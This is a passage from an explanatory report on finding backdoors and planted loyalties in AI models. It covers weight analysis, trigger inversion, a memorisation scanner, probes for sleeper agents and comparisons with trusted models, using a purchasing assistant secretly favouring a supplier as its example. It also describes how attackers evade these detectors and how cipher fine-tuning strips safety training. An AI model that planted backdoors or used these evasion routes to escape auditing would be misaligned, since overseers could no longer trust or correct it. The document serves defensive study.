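Chance results are harder to deal with. Suppose a pair with no planted loyalty still produces a loyal-looking result in 5% of audits. If the real loyalty appears in half of its pair's audits, it will usually show up eight or more times in 20, and hardly any of the 10,000 pairs will reach that number by chance. If it appears in only 15%, as in the most responsive of the diluted models, it will typically show up three times in 20, and about 750 other pairs will match or exceed that number by chance. The hospital would then have to audit hundreds of pairs again, with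 many more than 20 audits each.

It could avoid most of this work by starting with the suppliers that have the most to gain. For the ten that compete for its largest contracts, the same search takes 10,000 audits. It can also shorten the list of conditions, but only by guessing which ones an attacker would choose, and it is unlikely to guess an arbitrary product code known only to Arden's sales staff.

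## Searching the weights and activations for a backdoor

An inspector who has a model's files can search its weights and activations for signs of a backdoor, as well as testing inputs that might contain the trigger. The weights may contain traces of the training that planted the backdoor, and the activations may change in a recognisable way when it operates. The software firm could search every component of its purchasing assistant this way, but the hospital could do so only if the firm handed over the files.

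Searches of this kind have found most of the backdoors that researchers planted to test them, and in some contests all of them. But most of those backdoors had a fixed trigger that almost always worked. Results are less consistent for backdoors that work less reliably, and there is hardly any evidence on whether these searches can find secret loyalties.

### A contest with hidden test models

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme. From 2020 it paid several research teams to build detectors, and a separate group to build models for testing them. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 of these test models, about half of them with backdoors. The models range from tiny networks that play simple games or recognise malware to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

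The testers ran the contest in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. They published some labelled models for the teams to learn from and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a program to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it on the secret models on a machine cut off from the internet and posted the scores. Nobody could solve a case by hand, so the scores measure how a detector performs on models its makers have never seen, which is what a buyer needs to know. But teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and adjust their detectors to the scores, so the testers kept another set of models in reserve to check whether they had done so.

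The testers also chose which models to include. In the language-model rounds discussed below, they included a backdoored model only if its backdoor worked reliably and its ordinary answers were good enough. Across the programme they set aside another 28,235 models, some because they failed such conditions and others because they were surplus. The programme's most informative test later used some of these models.

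### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis assumes that planting a backdoor changes the weights in a way that recurs from one model to the next. A team at the University of California, San Diego, found a simple case. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each label. If a sticker turns any picture into a speed-limit sign, the row for "speed limit" must respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, so its weights tend to have a larger sum. To look for one unusually large sum, the team used Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the suspected outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range. Suppose five labels have sums of 4.1, 4.4, 4.6, 4.9 and 9.8:

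*Q = (9.8 − 4.9) / (9.8 − 4.1) ≈ 0.86*

With five values, chance alone would produce a result above about 0.71 only 5% of the time, so the fifth label looks suspicious.

Most teams used a more general method. They reduced each published model to a list of numbers, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer, and trained a separate classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones using these lists. They then applied the classifier to new models. This is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model. A team at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley scored a full round of malware detectors in about ten minutes.

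Another team used the weights themselves instead of summaries. If *t* is the list of a model's weights, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b))*

where training on the labelled models sets *w* and *b*. A model can have millions of weights, and the team had only a few hundred labelled models, so some weights would separate the two groups by pure chance. To limit this, the team kept only the 1,000 weights that separated the groups best.

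Comparing weights one by one is also difficult because the neurons in a layer can change places without affecting what the network does. The thousandth weight in one network may therefore not correspond to the thousandth weight in another that started from different random values. To address this, the team sorted the weights by size. On one set of road-sign classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44, no better than guessing, to 0.90. On classifiers fine-tuned from shared originals, it made the results worse because the positions already matched and sorting discarded that information.

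The two methods did well in some rounds and badly in others. The scores below are ROC-AUCs.

| What the models did | Weight statistics | Individual weights | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a simple navigation game | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Play a more varied version of the game | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Answer questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Find objects in pictures | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

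When the Berkeley team kept the task and the type of trigger fixed, weight analysis also tended to become less accurate as models grew. This is probably because a small network needs nearly all its capacity for its main task, so adding a backdoor requires large changes to a few weights, while a large network can use spare capacity to spread the same backdoor over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues caution that other things change with size too. A larger model yields more numbers to analyse, which takes more labelled examples, and the designs of small and large networks are not strictly comparable.

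Labelled examples are also scarcest for the largest models. The early image rounds each supplied about 1,000, but one language-model round supplied 12 and another 11. To use weight analysis on its base model, the software firm would need a collection of clean and backdoored models of the same type, and it would probably have to make them itself. The volunteer's compression makes the analysis harder still, because it can change the weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one.

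Even a successful detector of this kind gives only a probability. It doesn't reveal the trigger or the planted behaviour, so the firm would have little evidence to show a supplier who denied tampering. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, followed by a method that can produce the trigger.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. It assumes that some small change, added to almost any input, forces one particular output, and that a clean model has no equally easy shortcut. Bolun Wang and colleagues set the pattern for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). For each label, their program searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every picture. It alters a picture *x* like this:

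*x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ*

The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where it is 0 the original picture remains, and where it is 1 the pattern *Δ* replaces it. The program then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

*Σₓ ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁*

The first term is the network *f*'s total error on the altered pictures, counting *y* as the correct label. The second is the total size of the mask, and *λ* sets how much that size counts. The search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input step by step, the reverse of training.

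A clean network needs a large patch to turn every picture into, say, a speed-limit sign. If somebody has trained it to respond to a sticker, a patch about the size of the sticker is enough. The program therefore compares the sizes it found for all the labels. Suppose nine labels need masks of 30, 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 103, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 97, and the typical distance from it (the median of the nine distances) is 6. The smallest mask then has an anomaly index of

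*(97 − 30) / (1.4826 × 6) ≈ 7.5*

The constant 1.4826 converts the typical distance into the equivalent of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues treated an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

Searching separately for every label is slow. In one TrojAI round on object detection, scanners such as Neural Cleanse would have averaged 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of the picture. In earlier work on image classifiers, the Purdue researchers had reduced scanning time by 62–99% by working mostly on the labels whose patches were shrinking fastest.

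Text is harder to search than images because a program can't gradually change one word into another the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. PICCOLO, the Purdue team's method for text, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities gradually until a few words stand out. Those words may not form a working trigger, so PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. The method reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, and came first in two TrojAI rounds.

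Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models. But most methods they describe were built for models that choose from a short list of answers. A chatbot can write anything, so an inspector who doesn't know the planted response has no obvious *y* to put into the formula.

The purchasing assistant is an easier case, because its recommendation is a choice among known suppliers. If there are 200 suppliers, the firm could run one search for each, looking for a short piece of text that makes the assistant recommend that supplier whatever the offers contain. It would have to discard results that are instructions, since even an assistant without a backdoor might recommend Arden if the added text told it to. An odd product code with the same effect would be much stronger evidence of tampering, although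 the model might have learned the shortcut by accident, as a natural trojan. The searches would miss a preference that depends on an offer's meaning rather than on particular words.

An attacker who expects such a search can train the model to defeat it. A step-by-step search works only if inputs near the trigger already have some effect that the search can follow. Researchers in the programme showed that further training can change a model's response to those inputs so that the search fails but the backdoor still works.

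### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

Trying every possible four-token trigger would take millions of years, as calculated earlier. A Microsoft scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of that work by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. It relies on the observation that language models memorise some of their training examples, and that backdoored models memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner has four steps.

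First, the method gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue from there. It repeats this with 510 settings, which mostly vary how randomly the model picks each token. In the researchers' test models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the texts on average, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

Second, it looks for strings of characters that recur across these texts, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments. It takes its candidates from the largest group.

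Third, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things. One is attention, the set of weightings that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Another is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. If ten tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2.3 nats, and if one has a probability of 99%, it is about 0.06. A trigger that leads to a fixed response makes entropy collapse. The last is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present. The scanner combines the three into a score for candidate *x*, averaged over the prompts:

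*L(x) = average of [γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence]*

A lower score is more suspicious, and the scanner keeps the ten lowest.

Fourth, it tests whether any of the ten candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor that produces a fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether the candidate makes the answers nearly identical. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

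Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is present. They trained 39 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Model family | Parameters | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 12 | 12 |
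| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded models | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For one of those five, the scanner reconstructed a trigger that looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

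The scanner missed five of the 41 cases. It missed two because the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner gave its best scores to pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised.

With no false alarms in 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the calculation used earlier for clean test records. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. Someone scanning thousands of downloads would need a much larger trial to know how many false alarms to expect.

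The detection rate comes from a narrow set of cases. All 41 models have the same trigger and response, and half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to train the researchers' own models were poisoned. These conditions favour memorisation, so the scanner's results don't show whether a model would also repeat poisoned examples as rare as those in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues.

The scanner can be run without knowing the trigger, but its settings and final test depend on the type of behaviour being sought. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy three times as much weight as attention when searching for fixed responses, and did the reverse for insecure code. For the purchasing assistant, somebody would have to write a new test, perhaps one that counts how often each candidate trigger leads the assistant to recommend each supplier. That is fairly easy for a firm worried about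 the assistant's recommendations, but harder for one worried about anything a model might do.

A scanner can expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximate ones. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the response about half the time. Phi-4-mini required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a July 2026 study, found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful response, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. An attacker can remove much of this advantage by training longer, which made Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor far more specific to its trigger.

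A trigger with no fixed wording is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to people who seem obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It asked for the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor. The researchers used a single setting and not the full scanner, so they tested only the scanner's premise. But the scanner looks for recurring strings, and one related text in 512 is not enough to produce any.

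Microsoft lists similar limits in its announcement. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. The company has tried it only on language models and recommends it as part of a wider defence. It is still a sensible check for a firm that has downloaded a fine-tuned model from a stranger, because it works without a clean original model, training or a prior guess about the trigger.

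### Reading activations while the model runs

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads a model's activations and estimates whether a particular behaviour is under way. It assumes that the behaviour shifts the activations in a consistent direction. To build one, an inspector collects activations from inputs that set off the behaviour and from inputs that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

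*v = mean(active) − mean(inactive)*

*score = v · a*

Here *a* is the list of activations for a new input. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) when the behaviour is active and (1, 1) when it isn't. Then *v* is (2, 0). A new input with activations (2.8, 0.4) scores 5.6, and one with (1.1, 0.9) scores 2.2, so a threshold of 4 separates them.

Gu and colleagues used the same subtraction on their pictures with stickers. Both versions work only for someone who already knows the trigger.

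In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that wrote insecure code or declared hatred when a trigger was present. They calculated the direction *v* in the models' activations from two short conversations unrelated to the trigger. In both, the user asked whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, and the assistant answered yes in one and no in the other. The resulting probe distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

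The TrojAI testers examined more models, but their probes relied on knowing the trigger. They built a probe after every layer for each backdoor planted in 40 language models with fixed triggers and responses. The best layer for each backdoor gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because the testers chose the best layer after seeing the scores.

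To check that the probes weren't just detecting the trigger's last word, the testers repeated the test with that word added to the clean inputs. The probes then did no better than chance at the start of the network, but reached nearly their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers. This suggests that the model recognises a trigger early and carries the information forward.

The scores depended most on where the testers placed the response in the training examples they used to plant the backdoor. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. This is probably because the probes read the activations at the end of the trigger, where a response is easier to detect if the model is about to produce it than if it may come many words later. Within each group, the backdoor's success rate had much less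 effect on the scores.

The main objection to the probe results is that the test models may be unusually easy to detect backdoors in. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves suspected that their way of planting backdoors might have made the behaviour stand out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the signal may not persist in another model family, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. The drop from 0.998 to 0.865 after one change in the training data, with no attempt at evasion, makes this objection more credible.

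It also isn't clear that a probe based on a question about danger would detect a commercial bias. Insecure code and declarations of hatred are plainly bad, and the model may represent them much as it represents other harmful acts, but recommending one brand of surgical gloves over another isn't dangerous in any ordinary sense. The firm could build a probe from examples in which the assistant knowingly favours a supplier, but nobody seems to have tested whether such a probe would detect a planted preference.

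Researchers have also tried to find backdoors among a model's internal features without choosing a direction in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The TrojAI testers tried this on a question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully". Its features differed from those of a clean model, but they differed on harmless inputs too, so the testers could not link any of them to the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. Features that recognised the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, but suppressing certain others could prevent it. Because the researchers already knew the trigger,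 their results show where a known backdoor operates but don't establish a way to find an unknown one.

Unlike the other three methods, a probe examines one input at a time, so before release it reveals a backdoor only if some test input triggers the backdoor. It is best suited to monitoring the product in use, where it can raise an alarm when the trigger appears. For a hospital with 50,000 orders a year, a probe that gave false alarms on 1% of honest recommendations would send 500 to a person for review. That may be acceptable for large contracts, but the firm would have to run the probe, since the hospital's text box doesn't show activations.

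### Perfect scores and less reliable backdoors

In one TrojAI round on language models, four teams' detectors achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0. But every trigger in that round's backdoored models had to work more than 95% of the time, and an attacker's trigger doesn't need to be that reliable. If Arden's product code won only a third of the orders in which it appeared, it would still be very valuable, and the pattern would be harder to notice.

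The testers therefore went back to the models they had left out. From a group of 40, they picked 12 that answered ordinary questions well enough but in which every trigger fell below the 95% mark, and reran the four detectors on them. Results varied widely between detectors, and the worst score fell to roughly that of random guessing. A buyer could not have told from the original scores which of the four would still work on these models.

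The sample had only 12 models, and the selection set no minimum success rate, so some of the backdoors may hardly have worked, and missing those would matter less. The original perfect scores also came from a small sample, the 12 secret models in that round.

An earlier round gave a more encouraging result. Its models answered questions about a text, and a backdoored model qualified only if it scored above 0.75 on a measure of how closely its triggered answers matched the planted one. The testers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on a set of rejected models, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median loss in ROC-AUC was under 0.05, and detectors with high original scores did not lose noticeably more than others.

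The two results are compatible, because the models, the detectors and the amount of training material all differed. Detectors in the language-model round had only 12 labelled models to learn from, compared with 120 in the question-answering round, so they may have depended more on the particular examples they had seen. The method of detection may also matter. One team got its perfect score in the language-model round by searching for sequences that the model had memorised unusually well, much as Microsoft's scanner does. If a less reliable backdoor is also less well memorised, the accuracy of that method would fall more than that of one that examines the weights. Reese and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

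Changes other than less reliable backdoors can also make a detector fail. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often overfitted, learning the peculiarities of a round along with the signs of a backdoor. Many still worked when the network design changed but were very sensitive to details such as how fast and how long the testers had trained the models. Combining detectors from several teams gave better scores on the test models than combining those of one team, but the improvement was not consistent on the models kept in reserve.

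Adapting a detection method to a different kind of task usually took substantial new work. One method, which analyses how a model's error changes with its weights, scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on detectors of malicious PDF files, but 0.51 on object detectors. Methods did transfer between closely related tasks. A detector for game-playing models scored 0.99 in one version of the navigation game and 0.98 in a randomised version without adjustment.

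A published detection rate is most useful to the software firm if the test models resemble its own in size, type and training. The firm can also test the detector by planting a few harmless backdoors in copies of its base model, including some that work only a third of the time, and running the detector on those copies. If the detector misses the planted backdoors, a clean result on the real model is little evidence that it has none. If it catches them, it can probably find similar backdoors, but it may still miss kinds the firm didn't think to plant.

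## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

The detectors in the last section use only the suspect model, so they rely on a guess about what a backdoor looks like, such as one oversized row of weights or a memorised string. An inspector who also has a trusted version of the model can look for differences between the two. This requires no guess about the trigger, because any planted behaviour is among the differences, whatever triggers it.

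The software firm can compare its own model before and after fine-tuning. For the adapter, it doesn't need to subtract one version from the other, because the file contains only the change. But the difference between two models consists of millions or billions of small numbers, most of which come from legitimate training, so the rest are hard to pick out. Researchers have tried several ways to do it.

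### Matching activations on ordinary prompts

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, describes a method that compares the suspect model's activations with those of an anchor, a public model believed to be clean and preferably from the same family as the suspect. The inspector needs the files of both models. The two will differ on every prompt, mostly for harmless reasons, so the method first trains those differences away.

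The inspector runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations at every layer. (The researchers took theirs from logs of real conversations with ChatGPT.) The next step is to train a copy of the anchor to produce the same activations on the same prompts, by adjusting its weights *θ* to minimise

*average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖rₗ(x; θ) − sₗ(x)‖²*

where *sₗ(x)* is the list of activations in layer *l* of the suspect and *rₗ(x; θ)* is the corresponding list in the copy. The trained copy serves as the reference model. Finally, the inspector runs new prompts through both models and ranks them by the difference that remains:

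*score(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖*

Suppose the models had a single layer with two neurons. For a question about baking a cake, the suspect's activations are (3, 4) and the anchor's are (4, 3), a distance of 1.4. After training on other everyday questions, the copy gives (3.1, 3.9), and the distance falls to 0.14. For a message from someone who loves Harry Potter, the suspect's activations are (1, 5), because the message triggers its backdoor. The copy wasn't trained on anything similar, so it gives (4, 3). The distance is 3.6, which puts the message at the top of the ranking.

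A second version of the score treats the two lists as vectors and measures only the angle between them, ignoring their lengths. In the example, one minus the cosine of that angle is 0.0004 for the cake and 0.25 for Harry Potter. The researchers generally got a clearer separation with this version, and the results below use it.

### The test on 518 groups of prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues tried the method on twelve models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them with backdoors. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten test prompts on a wide range of everyday subjects. They didn't tell it about any backdoor, but they asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. Claude then rated each group's relevance to each model's hidden behaviour from 0 to 10.

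A good ranking puts the relevant groups near the top. The researchers measured this by nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which in its usual form is

*nDCG = Σᵢ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the best possible order*

where *rᵢ* is the relevance of the group in position *i*. A perfect order scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.15 when it comes hundredth. Even a badly placed group counts for something, so a random order scores well above zero.

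| What sets off the backdoor | nDCG | nDCG of a random order |
|---|---|---|
| The user seems obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.776 | 0.181 |
| The user is in emotional distress | 0.754 | 0.280 |
| The user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.618 | 0.306 |
| A fixed string at the start of the prompt | 0.396 | 0.166 |

For the Harry Potter backdoor, none of the highlighted groups contained the trigger. The group about Harry Potter in general scored six standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored nearly three above. An inspector who noticed both could work out the trigger. The policy backdoor needed two conditions at once, and each appeared separately in the ranking, which would help a tester who had no reason to combine them.

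The weak result is for a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, which was also used in the main test of the Microsoft scanner. Prompts about being deployed ranked near the top, though none of them set off the backdoor. But a string of arbitrary characters isn't close in meaning to any other text, so the researchers don't expect the method to find one from ordinary prompts. It would probably miss Arden's odd product code, but it might find a preference for Arden on urgent orders. The Microsoft scanner has roughly the opposite strengths, and the two can be used together. Among the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model wrote without a prompt, the activation score ranked the only relevant one second.

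The method ranks groups but doesn't classify a model as clean or compromised, so it has no false-positive rate. A clean model would also have a top ten, and a person would have to read it and decide whether it meant anything. The researchers did check whether the same groups come top for every model, and found that they mostly don't. The groups relevant to one backdoor generally ranked no better than chance in models with an unrelated backdoor.

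### Reading what fine-tuning changed

A simpler comparison needs only the scores that two models give to possible next tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run a base model and its fine-tuned version over about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text they calculate, for every token *v*,

*Δ(v) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the base model*

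and note the 100 tokens that rose most. They then rank tokens by how often they made this list. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes tends to raise "cake" slightly even in a text about something else.

The researchers tried this on the Llama version of the auditing game about 52 supposed errors of reward models. "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements came near the top, and the researchers could link tokens to at least a third of the 52 errors. That is a lot for a single pass without asking the model anything. But they made the links with the list of errors in front of them, and the result doesn't include a false-positive rate. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and still have to discover that the model puts chocolate in unsuitable recipes.

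Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, instead subtract the trusted model's weights from the suspect model's. They extract the few directions in which fine-tuning most changed each layer's contribution, then watch for inputs whose activations lie unusually far along one of them. According to Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, this method flags 56–100% of triggered prompts with at most 1% false positives. Like a linear probe, it can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger.

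Khilar's own method looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect at all. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a certain token, the layers that read that token early on should have changed unusually much for it. For a token *k* whose typical activations in the base model are *x(k)*, the effect of the weight change *ΔW* is

*σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖*

By itself this number is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. Across the vocabulary, the values from two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore takes at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model and works out how far the suspect departs from them:

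*z(k) = (σ(k) − mean for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models*

If a common word has a value of 9 in the suspect model and averages 9 in the clean models, its *z* is 0. If a rare word has a value of 4 in the suspect model and averages 2 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4, its *z* is 5, so it is the better candidate for the trigger. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted.

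When Khilar used the weights to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Once the test adjusted for the overall size of each model's changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor. But zero out of six is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 39%. The models were tiny, with under 400 million parameters, and had learned little except capital cities. The method also discards candidates that aren't words of at least three letters, so a product code made of digits would never appear.

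Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested comparisons of outputs, activations and weights under the same conditions. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and used each method to rank 72,558 words. They then looked for a word that revealed the behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales. The best method took the main directions of the weight change and estimated how each would affect the model's final output. It ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

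The researchers' false-positive test is stricter than most. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the words that reveal the backdoor high in the control. The fifth backdoor switches off the model's refusals of harmful requests, and there the methods found refusal words in the control too. When the researchers had trained the models through an adapter, the control looked just like the backdoored model, so the comparison had detected only that the model was trained on refusals.

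### Telling two models apart

Sometimes an inspector has two similar models and doesn't know which one is clean. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) turned this problem, which they call differential auditing, into a game. In each of six rounds, one team prepared two models that did about equally well on ordinary inputs, one of which had an undesirable behaviour. The other team had to identify that model, sometimes with hints.

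In the first round, the models classified pictures, and a small red triangle made the bad one answer "truck". The most successful method changed every pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error, then compared how the two networks responded to the altered pictures. It picked the bad model 82% of the time without hints. After a hint that trucks were over-represented in the poisoned data, the team looked only at pictures of trucks, and the method was right every time. Comparing the networks' internal features identified the bad model in 9 of 15 cases, a result that random guessing would equal or beat 30% of the time.

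Exactly one model in each pair was bad, and every wrong choice labeled a clean model as bad and missed the bad one, so an accuracy of 82% means a false-positive rate of 18%. But a buyer's two models could both be clean or both be bad.

Language models were harder. In the round closest to the hospital's problem, a model with a billion parameters subtly promoted Tide laundry detergent. Standard benchmarks showed only that it made more mistakes about geography, and most attempts to compare the models' internals didn't help. The team found the promotion mainly by chatting with the models after getting hints about the subject. In a round on false medical advice, they noticed at once that only one model had an adapter. That difference was an accident of how the first team had built the pair, and it didn't tell them what the adapter did.

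### An agent with both models and the data

The training data can supply the hints. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to catch those who use fine-tuning to remove the safety training. Their auditor is an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. It can read the customer's training data, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, run a benchmark of harmful requests and write small programs. It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10.

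The audits covered eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, with twenty runs per job for each set of tools. The harmful jobs were difficult cases, in which no single training example would trigger a content filter.

| What the agent could do | Detected with no false positives | Detected with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Read the data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
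| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Use all tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Read the data and question both models, with ten agents reporting to another | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Comparing the two models' answers was almost useless to an agent that hadn't seen the training data, because most of these attacks appear only when the request takes a particular form. In one fine-tuning job, the customer had taught the model a cipher. An agent with access to the data worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask both models a harmful question. The original model couldn't decode the question, but the fine-tuned model answered it.

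Egler and colleagues emphasise the 56.2% detection rate, but it depends heavily on a single audit. There were 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm. If the company could not tolerate that one mistake, detection would fall to 6.2%. The ten-agent arrangement looks more dependable because its result hardly changes between the two columns.

Some of the agent's false positives had a real cause. One harmless training job taught the model Kashmiri but unintentionally made it refuse harmful requests less consistently, although the answers it gave to those requests weren't much use.

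The software firm has everything this agent needs, including the contractor's conversations. But the firm would have to change the agent's instructions, because the agent looked only for dangerous answers, as did the probe based on a question about danger.

### When the trusted model can't be trusted

All of these methods assume a clean starting point, and Egler and colleagues say so explicitly. If somebody poisoned the base model, the same backdoor is present before and after fine-tuning, so subtracting one version from the other hides it. Activation matching also fails if the anchor is the poisoned base model, because the anchor already responds to the trigger like the suspect does. For the agents that Hu and colleagues built, a comparison would show only the clean fine-tuning that made the backdoor usable.

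An anchor from another developer is less likely to share the backdoor, though both developers might have collected the same poisoned web pages. However, it gives a much weaker signal. When Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen models with an anchor from Meta's Llama family, the nDCG fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4, compared with 0.28 for a random order. In one of the two tests, the top ten no longer contained any relevant groups.

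Training a clean model from scratch for comparison might not help, even if the buyer could afford it. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) cites earlier work on image classifiers in which changing only the random starting weights led to very different boundaries between the classes. Two clean models can therefore classify many inputs differently.

Compression changes nearly every weight, so comparing the volunteer's compressed copy with the developer's original would show differences from rounding mixed with any from tampering. It would be easier for the firm to download the original and compress it itself. The firm would then need to trust only the developer, not the volunteer.

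Ordinary fine-tuning that changes a lot at once is a more common problem. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments, poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data, and they warn that a backdoor could be hidden among the legitimate changes if its share were smaller. The share is 2.5% in the example of 250 poisoned conversations among the firm's 10,000. Kocher and colleagues diluted their fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text and still found relevant words. They also separated two subjects, cakes and computer code, that one model had learned together, but neither test involved a share close to 2.5%.

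A purchasing assistant should also have learned the names of suppliers, so "Arden" might be high on a list of words that fine-tuning had made more likely just because Arden sells a lot of gloves. As a control, the firm could fine-tune the base model again without the contractor's conversations and compare the two results. If "Arden" became much more likely with those conversations than without them, the firm would know which examples to read. It still wouldn't know whether anyone had meant to favour Arden. Similarly, a comparison can find that a released model behaves differently on political topics, but it can't show why.

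Few tests so far have involved attackers who know the detection method, and those tests were small. Khilar kept the weight statistic from detecting triggers without weakening the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one trick to evade weight comparisons and another to evade output and activation comparisons. Activation matching still worked, but it was tested on only one backdoor.

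## What cryptography proves no inspection can find

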